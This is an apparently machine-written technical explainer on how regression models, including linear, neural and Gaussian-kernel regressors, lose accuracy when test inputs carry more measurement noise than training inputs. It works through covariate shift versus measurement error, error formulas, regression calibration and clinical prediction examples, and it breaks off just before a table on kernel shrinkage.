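# How regression models degrade when test inputs are noisier than training inputs, and which input representations resist it

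## What does it mean for test inputs to be noisier than training inputs, and is that covariate shift?

A regression model learns from training examples to predict a number from measured inputs, and people then use it on new inputs whose answers they do not know. Research teams often collect the training data with a protocol and good instruments, while the readings at the point of use contain more random error. This violates the textbook assumption that both sets of inputs come from the same source.

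Blood pressure measurement is an example. Gästgivars, Ögren and colleagues (2026), in *Routine versus standardized blood pressure measurements*, compared two readings from each of 9,567 people in northern Sweden. One came from a screening programme in which trained nurses followed a written protocol and let the person rest for five minutes. The other came from an ordinary primary care visit, where staff had no specific instructions. The routine systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) was 4.0 mmHg higher on average, but the difference varied widely between people, with 95% limits of −26.8 and 34.8 mmHg. An analyst who knows the average difference can subtract it, but that leaves the scatter, which has a standard deviation of roughly 16 mmHg. Some of the scatter is real change in blood pressure, since the median interval between the two readings was 84 days, and some comes from errors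 in the nurses' readings.

The routine readings were also less informative about health. In a larger group of 19,720 people, those with a standardised reading of 140/90 or above had 2.11 times the rate of cardiovascular disease of those with normal pressure. With routine readings, the ratio was 1.43. Gästgivars and colleagues fitted a separate model to each kind of reading. A different problem arises when someone fits a model to standardised readings and then applies it to routine ones. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) examined this situation for clinical prediction models in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*.

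### Terms and notation

A regressor is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x) of the target y. Its squared error on one example is (y − f(x))². The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error over a test set, and it has the same units as the target. An RMSE is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually compared with that of the mean predictor, which ignores the input and always predicts the average training target. The mean predictor's RMSE is about the standard deviation of the target. If that standard deviation is 10, a regressor with an RMSE of 4 predicts better than the mean predictor, and one with an RMSE of 15 predicts worse.

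No regressor can have a lower expected squared error than the regression function, g*(x) = E[y | x], which gives the average target among all cases with input x. Most of the difficulty with noisy inputs arises because x here is the input the model receives, including any errors.

The clean input is the value without noise, and v is its variance. Training noise is the random error in the inputs during fitting, with variance τ², and test noise is the random error in the inputs during use, with variance σ². Unless stated otherwise, both have mean zero and are independent of the clean input and the target. A noise mismatch occurs when their distributions differ, and here we consider the case where σ² is greater than τ². Many experiments start with data that already contain some noise and add more to the test inputs only. Variances of independent errors add, so σ² is then τ² plus the variance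 of the added noise.

### Two kinds of regressor

Kernel ridge regression predicts by comparing a new input with every training input, using a kernel k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at a distance of 3ℓ. The prediction is a weighted sum of these scores over the n training inputs, f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x). The fit minimises the average squared error on the training set plus a penalty λ‖f‖² that grows with the complexity of the function. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) gives the closed-form solution without reweighting of the examples as c = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities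 between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of training targets. Solving for c takes time proportional to n³, which becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 examples.

A neural regressor passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer but the last computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer computes a weighted sum, which is the prediction. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that lower the squared error on the training set. The early layers therefore learn features of the input, and the last layer is in effect a linear regression on those features. The features depend on the training inputs, including any noise in them, whereas in kernel ridge regression the analyst chooses the similarity measure before the fit, apart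 from a few settings such as ℓ.

### When extra noise is covariate shift and when it is not

Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and targets in training and in use. The collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines covariate shift as the special case in which the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the target given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. The regression function depends only on p(y | x), so the same function remains the best possible predictor after the shift.

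The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. It calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the target. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) justifies this assumption on the grounds that if a mechanism turns x into y, a change in how often each x occurs gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. The same paper warns that a fitted model may still need adapting, because with finite training data it may be a simple function that is accurate where training inputs are dense and poor where the new inputs fall.

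Whether noisier inputs fit this definition depends on whether the target follows the clean input or the noisy one. In a simple example, y = x and the clean training inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v = 1. The test inputs have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to them.

Suppose first that the extra variation in the inputs is real. Patients at a new clinic vary more than those in the training set, and the target varies with them. The inputs now have variance 2, but a patient whose reading is 2 has a true value of 2, so y is still 2. This is covariate shift, and the rule "predict x" remains perfect.

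Suppose instead that the instrument adds the disturbance. This measurement noise changes what the model receives, while the target still follows the clean input. A reading of 2 can come, for example, from a true value of 2 and no error, a true value of 1 and an error of 1, or a true value of 0 and an error of 2. True values near 0 are common and large errors are rare, and the most likely combination is the halfway one, 1 + 1. It has about 2.7 times the probability density of either 2 + 0 or 0 + 2, and the possibilities are symmetric around it, so the average of y among all patients with a reading of 2 is 1.

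| Situation | Variance of the model's inputs | Average y when the input is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, clean inputs | 1 | 2 |
| True input has moved | 2 | 2 |
| Measurement noise | 2 | 1 |

For Gaussian inputs and noise, the general formula is E[y | observed w] = w · v/(v + σ²). *Reflection on modern methods* gives the same ratio in medical statistics as the factor by which a regression slope shrinks when an analyst fits the line to error-prone readings of the exposure. Noise also makes the target uncertain. In this example a clean input determines y exactly, but given a noisy input y has variance vσ²/(v + σ²), here one half, which no regressor that receives only the noisy reading can remove. Both the mean and the variance of p(y | x) therefore differ between training and use, so this does not meet the definition of covariate shift.

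Whether noisier inputs are a covariate shift depends on what the model predicts, not only on the physical origin of the noise. If y is the dose that a doctor prescribes after looking at the recorded pressure, y depends on the recorded number, including its error. Hurried readings are then a covariate shift for a model that predicts doses, but measurement noise for a model that predicts heart disease.

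The inputs alone also don't reveal which case applies. In the table, the moved input and the noisy measurement have the same distribution, a Gaussian with variance 2. They also have the same likelihood ratio (the test density of an input divided by its training density), so any correction that uses only this ratio treats them identically. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, prove a version of this for models with several inputs. In their example, y depends on an unobserved cause C₁, an observed cause C₂ and random noise, and X is a noisy stand-in for C₁. Adding noise of equal variance to C₁ or to X produces the same distribution of everything the model observes, but noise on C₁ makes X more informative about y, while noise on X makes it less informative. If all the original variances are 1, the best weight on X is 1/2. Extra noise of variance 2 raises it to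 3/4 if added to C₁ and lowers it to 1/4 if added to X. No rule that uses only unlabelled test inputs can choose correctly in both situations without knowledge of how the instrument behaves or some test targets.

A change in the distribution of the clean input is covariate shift for a model with exact inputs, but generally not for a model whose training inputs were already noisy. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) considers low-cost air-quality sensors used to predict the pollutant concentration reported by a reference analyser. Even if the sensors' response to a given concentration stays the same, a change in pollution levels can change the prediction that a given reading supports. In the formula above, with the noise variance fixed at 1, a reading of 2 predicts 1 when v = 1 but 1.5 when v = 3, because large true values are less rare when the true values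 are more spread out.

### How papers use the term

Much of the machine learning literature uses "covariate shift" for both cases. Law, Yau and Sejdinovic (2017), in *Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance*, add Gaussian noise to the test inputs of a regression problem, leave the targets unchanged, and call the result covariate shift. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) measures "robustness under covariate shift" with 15 kinds of image corruption, including Gaussian noise. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures the strength of covariate shift by the standard deviation of the input noise, although the noise is in the training data and the test set is unperturbed. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) also treats corrupted inputs as covariate shift and tries to estimate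 an operator that undoes the corruption, which makes sense only if the target depends on the clean input.

Loosely calling input noise covariate shift does little harm with images. A photograph of a frog with moderate pixel noise still plainly shows a frog, so the label is almost as certain as before. Clean training photographs also hardly ever resemble noisy ones, so the training data barely constrain p(y | x) in the region where the noisy images lie. Neither is true of a regression on a few numbers, where a noisy reading of 2 looks exactly like a clean reading of 2 but has a different best prediction.

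There are more exact terms for this problem. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 collection distinguishes "simple covariate shift" from "domain shift", in which a hidden state of the world stays the same but the way it turns into recorded inputs changes. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses "measurement shift" for domain shifts that generally arise from a change of measurement system, such as a hospital's new scanner. Its method adjusts the early part of a network until the features have the same distribution as in training. This suits a change in brightness, which a network can reverse. Random noise is harder to correct because it destroys information. In the example with y = x, each prediction would still be uncertain even after the readings were matched to the training distribution.

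### Noise as a function of frequency

Additive noise has a simple effect on the characteristic function of a random variable. The characteristic function of X at frequency ω is φ(ω) = E[exp(iωX)], which is the average of cos(ωX) plus i times the average of sin(ωX), where i is the square root of −1. This function completely determines the distribution of X. Its values at low frequencies capture the distribution's broad shape, and its values at high frequencies capture the fine detail.

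If the noise E is independent of the clean input X, the characteristic function of X + E is the product of the characteristic functions of X and E. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², the characteristic function of E is exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ² = 1, this factor is 0.88 at ω = 0.5, 0.61 at ω = 1 and 0.01 at ω = 3. Gaussian noise therefore preserves most of the broad shape of the input distribution but removes nearly all of its fine detail.

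The Gaussian factor is also positive at every frequency. Law and colleagues call noise with this property symmetric positive definite, or SPD. Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t noise are also SPD. Uniform noise is symmetric but not SPD, because its characteristic function is negative at some frequencies. Multiplying a complex number by an SPD noise factor shortens it without changing its direction, so the factor leaves phase features, which keep only the direction, unchanged.

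### Inputs that are bags of samples

Characteristic functions describe distributions, not single readings. In some problems, however, each input is a set of samples, called a bag, with one target for the whole set. Distribution regression is the task of predicting that target from the probability distribution that the bag's samples come from.

The standard example, which Law and colleagues use, is predicting aerosol optical depth, a measure of how strongly fine particles in the air dim light, from satellite images. A sensor measures it at one location, and a satellite photographs the surrounding area. Each bag consists of 100 randomly chosen pixels within 20 km of the sensor, each pixel is a list of 16 numbers, and the sensor's measurement is the bag's single target. The dataset has 800 bags, 640 for training and 160 for testing, and the mean predictor's RMSE is 0.206. Some pixels show cloud,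 so the bags are noisy before anyone adds noise. Galaxy clusters present a similar problem, where the bag is the velocities of the objects in a cluster and the target is the cluster's total mass.

To turn a bag into an ordinary list of numbers, one can choose some frequencies and average the cosine and sine of the samples at each frequency. These averages, called the bag's Fourier features, estimate the characteristic function at those frequencies.

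Noise on the pixels spreads out the distribution behind the bag but leaves the aerosol reading unchanged. By the strict definition, this is measurement noise again. A single reading of 2 can't be split into signal and error, but a bag's 100 samples show the approximate shape of a distribution, and independent noise changes that shape in a known way. If some feature of the distribution is unaffected by the noise, the target given that feature has the same distribution in training and in use, as long as the clean bags still come from the same population. With only 100 samples per bag, the feature can be only approximately unaffected.

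## How much error does test noise add, and does noise in training help?

Noise in a test input makes a regressor evaluate its function at a different point. The added error depends on how steeply the function changes near that point, and a short calculation gives its size when the noise is small. We can use the same calculation on the training set to find how noise in the training inputs changes the fit.

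### The cost of a small amount of noise

We assume the fitted regressor f has second derivatives. Each component of the clean input x receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and ε is the vector of these errors.

For small errors, f(x + ε) is roughly f(x) plus two corrections. The larger one is ∇f · ε, where the gradient ∇f lists the slope of f in each input direction. The smaller one comes from the curvature of f and grows with the square of the errors. Now square the difference between f(x + ε) and the target y, and average over the noise. Every term with a single factor of ε averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero. Two terms proportional to σ² remain:

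added squared error ≈ σ² × mean of [ |∇f|² + (f − y)Δf ]

Here |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes, Δf is the sum of the second derivatives in each input direction, and the mean is over the test examples.

The slope term is never negative and grows with the steepness of f. The curvature term can have either sign. At the top of a false peak in f, f − y is positive and Δf is negative, so their product reduces the total. Noise blurs the false peak, which offsets some of the added error. If f equals the regression function of the clean inputs, f − y averages to zero at every x, so the curvature term is zero. In a linear model, Δf is zero everywhere, so the added error is exactly σ² times the sum of the squared weights at any noise level.

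Two models can therefore have the same error on clean inputs and very different errors on noisy ones. Suppose two inputs are always identical when clean, and the target equals their common value. A model with weights 0.5 and 0.5 predicts perfectly on clean inputs, and so does a model with weights 10 and −9. The squared weights sum to 0.5 in the first model and 181 in the second, so independent noise of variance 0.01 on each input adds 0.005 to the first model's mean squared error and 1.81 to the second's.

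### A sine wave under noise

The small-noise formula fails when the noise moves the input far enough that the function is no longer close to a straight line over that distance. We can see where this happens for a sine wave, because its error has an exact formula. Let the target be y = sin(kx), and let x be uniform over a whole number of periods. The model is the same function as the target, so the clean error is zero. The mean of |∇f|² = k²cos²(kx) is k²/2, so the small-noise formula gives an added error of k²σ²/2.

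The exact error is the average of the square of sin(kx + kε) − sin(kx). When the square is expanded, each squared sine averages 1/2 and the cross term averages −E[cos(kε)]. For Gaussian noise, E[cos(kε)] is the characteristic function of the noise at frequency k, exp(−k²σ²/2). The exact error is therefore 1 − exp(−k²σ²/2), which matches the approximation for small kσ and levels off at 1 for large kσ.

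The mean predictor has an error of 0.5 here, the variance of a sine wave. The model does worse than the mean predictor once exp(−k²σ²/2) falls below one half, which happens at kσ ≈ 1.18, when the standard deviation of the noise is about 19% of the wavelength. With still larger noise, the prediction is a random point on the sine wave, unrelated to the target, and its error is twice that of the mean predictor.

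Some of this error is unavoidable. The best possible prediction from a noisy reading w is exp(−k²σ²/2) · sin(kw), the same wave with a smaller amplitude. Its error is (1 − exp(−k²σ²))/2, which never exceeds 0.5.

| kσ | Small-noise formula | Exact error of the unchanged model | Error of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.316 |
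| 2 | 2.000 | 0.865 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 4.500 | 0.989 | 0.500 |

When the noise is small, the unchanged model is almost as good as the best predictor. The gap between them grows roughly with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, so refitting for the new noise level barely reduces the error at kσ = 0.25 but removes nearly half of it at kσ = 2.

Comparing input distributions can miss this damage completely. If x is a uniformly distributed angle, adding noise leaves it uniform, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 everywhere while the error rises from 0 to 1.

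### Mismatch in linear regression

Training inputs usually contain some noise too. The simplest case is a regression on one variable with y = x, where the clean input has variance v = 1 and the noise has variance τ² in training and σ² at test. With plenty of data, least squares gives the slope c = v/(v + τ²) = 1/(1 + τ²), because training noise shrinks the true slope of 1. The prediction for a noisy test reading x + ε is c(x + ε), with average squared error (1 − c)² + c²σ².

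The first part, (1 − c)², is the error from a slope that is too shallow for clean inputs. The second part is the error from test noise that passes through the model. A shallower slope raises the first and lowers the second.

| Training noise τ² | Slope c | Error at σ² = 0 | Error at σ² = 1 | Error at σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

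In each column, the model whose training noise equals the test noise has the smallest error. This holds for every σ², because the best slope for test noise σ² is 1/(1 + σ²), and training noise of the same variance produces that slope. Training noise helps only when the test inputs are also noisy. With clean test inputs, raising τ² from 0 to 4 increases the error by 0.64.

Noise only in the test inputs adds more error than the same amount of noise only in the training inputs. A model trained on clean inputs has an error of 4 at σ² = 4, which is 3.2 above the best possible. Training at τ² = 4 and testing on clean inputs adds only 0.64. The mean predictor has an error of 1 here, and a fitted line does worse than that once σ² exceeds 1 + 2τ². With clean training inputs, this happens once the noise is larger than the signal. A line's predictions keep growing as readings become more extreme, whereas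 those of a Gaussian-kernel regressor shrink towards zero far from the training data.

The advantage of matched noise extends beyond this example. Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove that ordinary least squares on noisy inputs converges to the best prediction in linear models with several inputs and in polynomial models with one noisy input. The proof assumes that the clean values and the errors are Gaussian, and that the errors have the same size and correlations at prediction time as in training. The fitted coefficients are wrong as estimates of how the target depends on the clean input, but replacing them with the true coefficients makes predictions from noisy readings worse. For other nonlinear models, Kukush and Senko recommend fitting the target's average given the noisy reading directly, instead of inserting noisy readings into the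 formula for clean ones. A flexible regressor fitted to noisy inputs does this by default.

### Evidence from clinical prediction models

Luijken and colleagues studied the same mismatch in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so their numbers don't transfer directly to squared error on a continuous target. They first compared three settings in samples of a million simulated patients: models fitted to precise measurements and applied to noisy ones, models fitted and applied to noisy measurements, and models fitted to noisy measurements and applied to precise ones. They then ran 432 scenarios 10,000 times each, with 2,000 patients for fitting and 2,000 for testing. The clean predictor had a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2.

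They used three measures. The c-statistic is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. These are the results for one predictor with purely random noise, averaged over the noise levels:

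| Noise in use, relative to the fit | c-statistic, fit → use | Calibration slope in use | Brier score, fit → use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.745 → 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204 → 0.257 |
| Equal | 0.700 → 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217 → 0.218 |
| Smaller | 0.655 → 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230 → 0.220 |

About half of the simulated patients had the outcome, so a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The average model under extra test noise scored 0.257, which is slightly worse.

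With one predictor, changing the slope doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the c-statistic here depends only on how noisy the readings are in use, not on whether that noise matches the training noise. Mismatch does distort the size of the predictions. In linear regression the calibration slope would be (1 + τ²)/(1 + σ²), which gives 0.25, 0.40 and 0.63 for the three pairs of noise levels behind the 0.38 in the table.

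The table also supports the asymmetry found in linear regression, since fitting on readings that were too clean raised the Brier score more than fitting on readings that were too noisy. In the top row, the model was fitted on the more precise readings and used on the noisier ones, and it scored 0.257. The matched score for the noisier readings is 0.230, because the bottom row's model was fitted at those same noise levels, so the mismatch added 0.027. In the bottom row, the model was used on the more precise readings and scored 0.220, which is 0.016 above the matched score of 0.204.

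A team can miss the bottom-row problem if the model scores better in use. When a team develops a model on routine records and validates it on a clinical trial, where staff measure carefully, the c-statistic and Brier score may improve even though the predicted risks are too close to the average. Luijken and colleagues advise researchers to fit and validate models on measurements made the way clinics will make them, even if a stricter protocol would reduce the error. In models with two predictors, they also found less damage when one predictor was measured the same way throughout.

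Survival models, which predict the time until an event, can also cross the threshold at which a model becomes useless. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, fitted and validated such models on precise readings, then altered the readings at the point of use with noise, constant shifts and changes of scale. Their accuracy index is 0 for a model that ignores all patient information and negative for one that does worse. It was 0.17 with unchanged readings and fell as low as −0.17 across the scenarios. For a model about to go into use, they propose choosing the predictor whose measurement will change, finding plausible error sizes in the literature, adding errors of those sizes to the validation data and reporting the resulting performance. This simulation needs no data from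 the new setting, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the assumed errors are.

### Correcting the readings instead of the model

Instead of refitting a model made for clean inputs, an analyst can use regression calibration to convert each noisy reading into an estimate of the clean value. The method replaces each reading with the average clean value for that reading, estimated from a validation study in which each person has both an accurate and a noisy measurement. In the linear example with σ² = 4, the correction multiplies each reading by 0.2 and lowers the error of the model fitted on clean inputs from 4 to 0.80, the lowest possible.

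The validation study often comes from a different population, which can make regression calibration unreliable. *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2025) separates two assumptions: that the instrument behaves the same way in both studies, and that the true values have the same distribution. The first is often reasonable, but the second often fails. Regression calibration needs both, because a change in the distribution of true values alters what a reading predicts, as a change in pollution levels does for an air-quality reading.

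One simulation used a main study of 10,000 people and a validation study of 500, with the mean and variance of the true values 20% smaller in the validation study. Without correction, the estimated slope between the true value and the outcome was 33% too small under moderate noise and 66% too small under heavy noise. Ordinary regression calibration overshot by 8% and 17%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope only about half the time. The shrinkage factor v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the true values and σ² is the noise variance, accounts for these errors in the slope. If σ² is half of v in the main study, the factor is 0.667 there and 0.615 in the validation study. Calibration divides the main study's slope by the validation study's factor, so the corrected slope is 0.667/0.615 times the true one, or 8% too large.

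Their remedy uses the validation study only for the instrument's behaviour and estimates the spread of the true values from the main study's readings. For one variable with simple additive noise, the correction factor becomes 1 − σ²/Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of the readings in the main study. This reduced the bias to about 1% or less but made the estimate less precise. Under heavy noise, with both assumptions true, the standard error was 0.150, compared with 0.067 for the ordinary method. Rescaling test inputs by their own spread also uses Var(w), but it can't separate noise from real variation without a value for σ².

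Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, prove that a correction estimated in a validation study gives an unbiased slope in the main study whenever the true values have the same variance in both studies, after adjustment for the other variables in the model. The mean and the shape of the distribution can differ. Even when the variances differ, the corrected slope is usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. The paper lists the exceptions, which reduce to one case when a reading equals the true value plus noise: the correction moves the slope further from the truth only if the variance of the true values in the validation study is less than half of that in the main study.

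Both papers estimate slopes. Prediction is less sensitive than slope estimation to an error in the correction factor, but more sensitive to a shift in the population mean. Squared error changes slowly near the best slope. With v = 1, noise variance 2, and a correction factor from a population with the same mean but 20% less variance, the prediction error is 0.674, compared with 0.667 with the right factor and 2 with no correction. A 17% bias in the slope therefore raises prediction error by only about 1%. But the correction pulls each reading towards the population average, so if that average has moved, every prediction is off by a constant.

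Luijken and colleagues doubt that such corrections will help much in practice, because they require individual data from both settings and because differences in measurement are hard to separate from differences between patients. The noise can also be large. In the validation study of 658 men that the 2025 paper used, energy intake from a food questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.25 with a more accurate measurement. An analyst with such a study, or with repeated readings from which to estimate σ², can correct for the noise. Without either, it is safer to match the training data to the conditions of use.

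### Training noise as a smoothness penalty

An analyst with clean training data who expects noisy test data can add artificial noise to the training inputs and leave the targets unchanged. If each pass through the data uses fresh noise of variance τ², the small-noise formula gives an average training error equal to the clean training error plus τ² times the mean of |∇f|² + (f − y)Δf. Near a good fit the curvature term, (f − y)Δf, is small, so training approximately minimises the clean error plus τ² times the mean of |∇f|², which penalises steep slopes. The same mean multiplies σ² when the test inputs are noisy.

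For a linear model, the penalty is exactly τ² times the sum of the squared weights, as in ridge regression. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, any such penalty selects weights of nearly 0.5 each rather than 10 and −9. Christopher Bishop derived the general connection between training noise and penalties of this kind in his 1995 paper *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*.

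Researchers first added noise to training inputs to prevent overfitting, with clean test inputs in mind. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* (Koistinen and Holmstrom, 1991) shows what a network learns from such data. Suppose we pick a training example at random, add noise of scale h to its input, keep its target and repeat this indefinitely. The best prediction at a point x is then a weighted average of the training targets, with more weight on examples whose inputs are close to x. This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, with h as its length scale. A larger h gives more weight to distant examples, which makes the function smoother.

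They tested this on a sine wave with noisy targets, using a network with 40 adjustable weights. With 40 training examples, the mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.0218 for ordinary training and 0.0104 for training with noise added to both inputs and targets. With 80 examples the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.0076 and 0.0053 respectively. Direct kernel regression did better than either, with errors of at most 0.0045 for 40 examples and 0.0025 for 80. The researchers acknowledged choosing favourable conditions and warned that the noise level needs careful selection, for example by cross-validation, which scores each candidate level on examples left out of the fit.

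This benefit is absent from the first column of the linear table, where training noise only harms predictions on clean inputs, because the table assumes unlimited data and a model of the right form, which leaves no overfitting to prevent. A model with 40 weights trained on 40 examples overfits substantially. Added noise can therefore help by limiting overfitting, which matters less as the data grow, and by preparing the model for noisy test inputs, which matters however much data there is.

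### Linear regression with many inputs

When the number of inputs is close to the number of examples, noise in the training data is a less reliable penalty. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) derives the test error of linear regression with d inputs and N examples when both are large and d/N stays fixed. It assumes that the clean inputs lie in a low-dimensional space, that the targets are an exact linear function of the clean inputs, and that the training noise has no preferred direction. The clean test inputs can come from any distribution within that space. If several weight vectors fit the training data equally well, the method takes the shortest.

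The test error is the error on clean test inputs plus a noise term, which is the variance of the test noise in each input times the sum of the squared weights, as in the small-noise formula. When the clean signal is strong, the noise term dominates and the error is nearly proportional to the variance of the test noise.

The weights grow very large when d is close to N. Training noise discourages large weights because they would multiply the noise and worsen the fit. However, the training set contains only one fixed draw of the noise, and when d ≈ N, that draw is almost zero in some combinations of inputs. Large weights on those combinations barely increase the training error, but they multiply the fresh noise in the test inputs. The test error therefore peaks at d = N and falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent.

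In theory, when d is below N, training on one draw of noise instead of the average over all draws produces a relative excess error that approaches (d/N)/(1 − d/N). This is 11% with ten examples per input, 100% with two, and 900% when d is 90% of N. Choosing the best level of training noise does not remove the peak in error near d = N. More data helps if d is already below N, and Kausik and colleagues show that copies of the same examples with fresh noise can serve as the extra data. If d is above N, a moderate number of copies can move the model closer to the peak and increase its error.

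They checked the formulas by fitting linear models to noisy images from CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, and testing them on CIFAR and two other image collections. When they projected the images onto 25 to 150 main directions of variation, so that the low-dimensional assumption held exactly, predicted and measured errors differed by less than 1% on average. On the original images, the predicted and measured error curves had the same shape, but their values no longer matched closely. The theory also leaves out noise in the targets, which most regression problems have.

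### Neural networks across noise levels

In *Reconstructing the Hamiltonian from the local density of states using neural networks*, Paul, Ma and Nuckolls (2025) directly tested the effect of noise on neural regression. They trained networks to recover the energy landscape that electrons move through. Each input is a 64 × 64 map of how many electron states are available at each point near a given energy. A scanning tunnelling microscope can measure such maps, but this study used 1,200 simulated ones. The target is the potential energy at each grid point, scaled so that always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

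The network trained on clean data had a mean squared error of 0.0046 on clean maps. The researchers then trained four more versions with different amounts of added noise and tested all five over a range of noise levels. In the main experiment, the noise was spatially smooth and typically as wide as the landscape's features, so simple local averaging could not remove it. They measured the noise's strength relative to the standard deviation of the clean maps.

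The network trained on clean data kept its error below 0.1 until the test noise reached about 20% of the signal. Noise of that size has only 4% of the signal's variance, but it raised the error about twentyfold. The network trained with the most noise kept its error below 0.05 until the test noise was almost as large as the signal. If the first network's error was about 0.1 at 20% noise, it added more than twice the noise's variance to its predictions, while the second added less than a tenth of the noise's variance.

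Matched noise of that size would leave an error of 0.5 in the one-variable linear example. The network can do much better because its input is a map of 4,096 related values, and the true maps have a structure that the noise lacks. The training procedure probably helped too, because the researchers drew each training map's noise level at random between zero and the maximum. The most robust network was therefore trained on maps ranging from clean to very noisy. This result supports training on a range of noise levels, but it doesn't show whether training at exactly the test noise level would have worked better at any given level.

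In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) varied the training and test noise levels independently on a finer grid. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, and added noise by replacing each pixel, with probability p, by a random value. Accuracy at each test noise level was highest when the training noise level was close to it, as in the linear table. Every network was most accurate on clean test images.

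The study also found that networks trained on very noisy images can classify clean ones surprisingly well. With 80% of the pixels replaced in training, accuracy on clean images was still about 70% or more on three datasets, where guessing would give 10%. The study explains this with a calculation for very wide networks. As the corruption approaches 100%, the network's score for each class depends only on how closely the test image resembles the average clean training image of that class. The noise in individual images cancels in the average, so more training examples and more pixels both improve the result.

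This robustness would not carry over fully to regression. In the same calculation, the informative part of each score shrinks in proportion to the fraction of pixels that survive. A classifier picks the highest score, which stays the same when all the differences shrink by the same factor. In regression the output is itself the prediction, so shrinking it changes the prediction. For example, the linear model with τ² = 4 ranks clean inputs perfectly, but its predictions are a fifth of the right size and its error is 0.64.

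Often the analyst doesn't know the test noise in advance. Averaged over all levels of test corruption, the digit classifiers did best with a training corruption of about 0.65. Moderate training noise is also best in the linear table if σ² is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 4, where the average errors of the three models are 1.67, 0.67 and 0.71. Because the linear error rises linearly with σ², the best training noise is the average test variance, here 5/3, which lowers the average error to 0.63. If the worst case matters more than the average, the model with τ² = 4 is the safest of the three, since its error never exceeds 0.80. A linear model has to use the same compromise for every input because the noise level can't be determined from a single reading. It can be estimated from a map with thousands of pixels, so a network trained on many noise levels can learn to adjust its predictions accordingly.

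## What does input noise do to a kernel regressor?

A linear model passes test noise to its predictions in full, while a neural network's response depends on the features it has learned. Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel is also nonlinear, but its average prediction under Gaussian input noise has an exact formula at every noise level.

### The average kernel value

A kernel regressor predicts f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) is the similarity between the training input xᵢ and the test input x. Training fixes the weights cᵢ, so test noise can change the prediction only through these similarity scores. The average prediction at a noisy input x + ε is the same weighted sum, with each score replaced by its average over the noise.

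With a single input, the score plotted against x is a bell curve centred on xᵢ, with the shape of a Gaussian density of variance ℓ². Averaging over the noise blends many shifted copies of this curve. The result is again Gaussian in shape, and its variance is the sum ℓ² + σ². The area under the curve stays the same, so the wider curve must be lower, by a factor of ℓ/√(ℓ² + σ²). With d inputs and independent noise in each, the score is a product of d such curves, which gives

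average of k(x′, x + ε) = (ℓ²/(ℓ² + σ²))^(d/2) · exp(−|x − x′|²/(2(ℓ² + σ²)))

The leading factor is below 1, so it pulls the average prediction towards zero. The exponential's length scale grows from ℓ to √(ℓ² + σ²), which blurs the fitted function. Training points close to the clean input lose influence and distant ones gain some, with the crossover at a distance of ℓ√d when the noise is small.

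Shrinkage towards zero makes sense only if the analyst has centred the targets. If a model were fitted directly to systolic pressures of around 130 mmHg, its predictions would drift towards 0 mmHg on very noisy readings. If the analyst subtracts the average target before fitting and adds it back to the predictions, they drift towards the training average, as the mean predictor's do.

### Length scale and number of inputs

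The leading factor depends strongly on the number of inputs. These are its values when the test noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each input:

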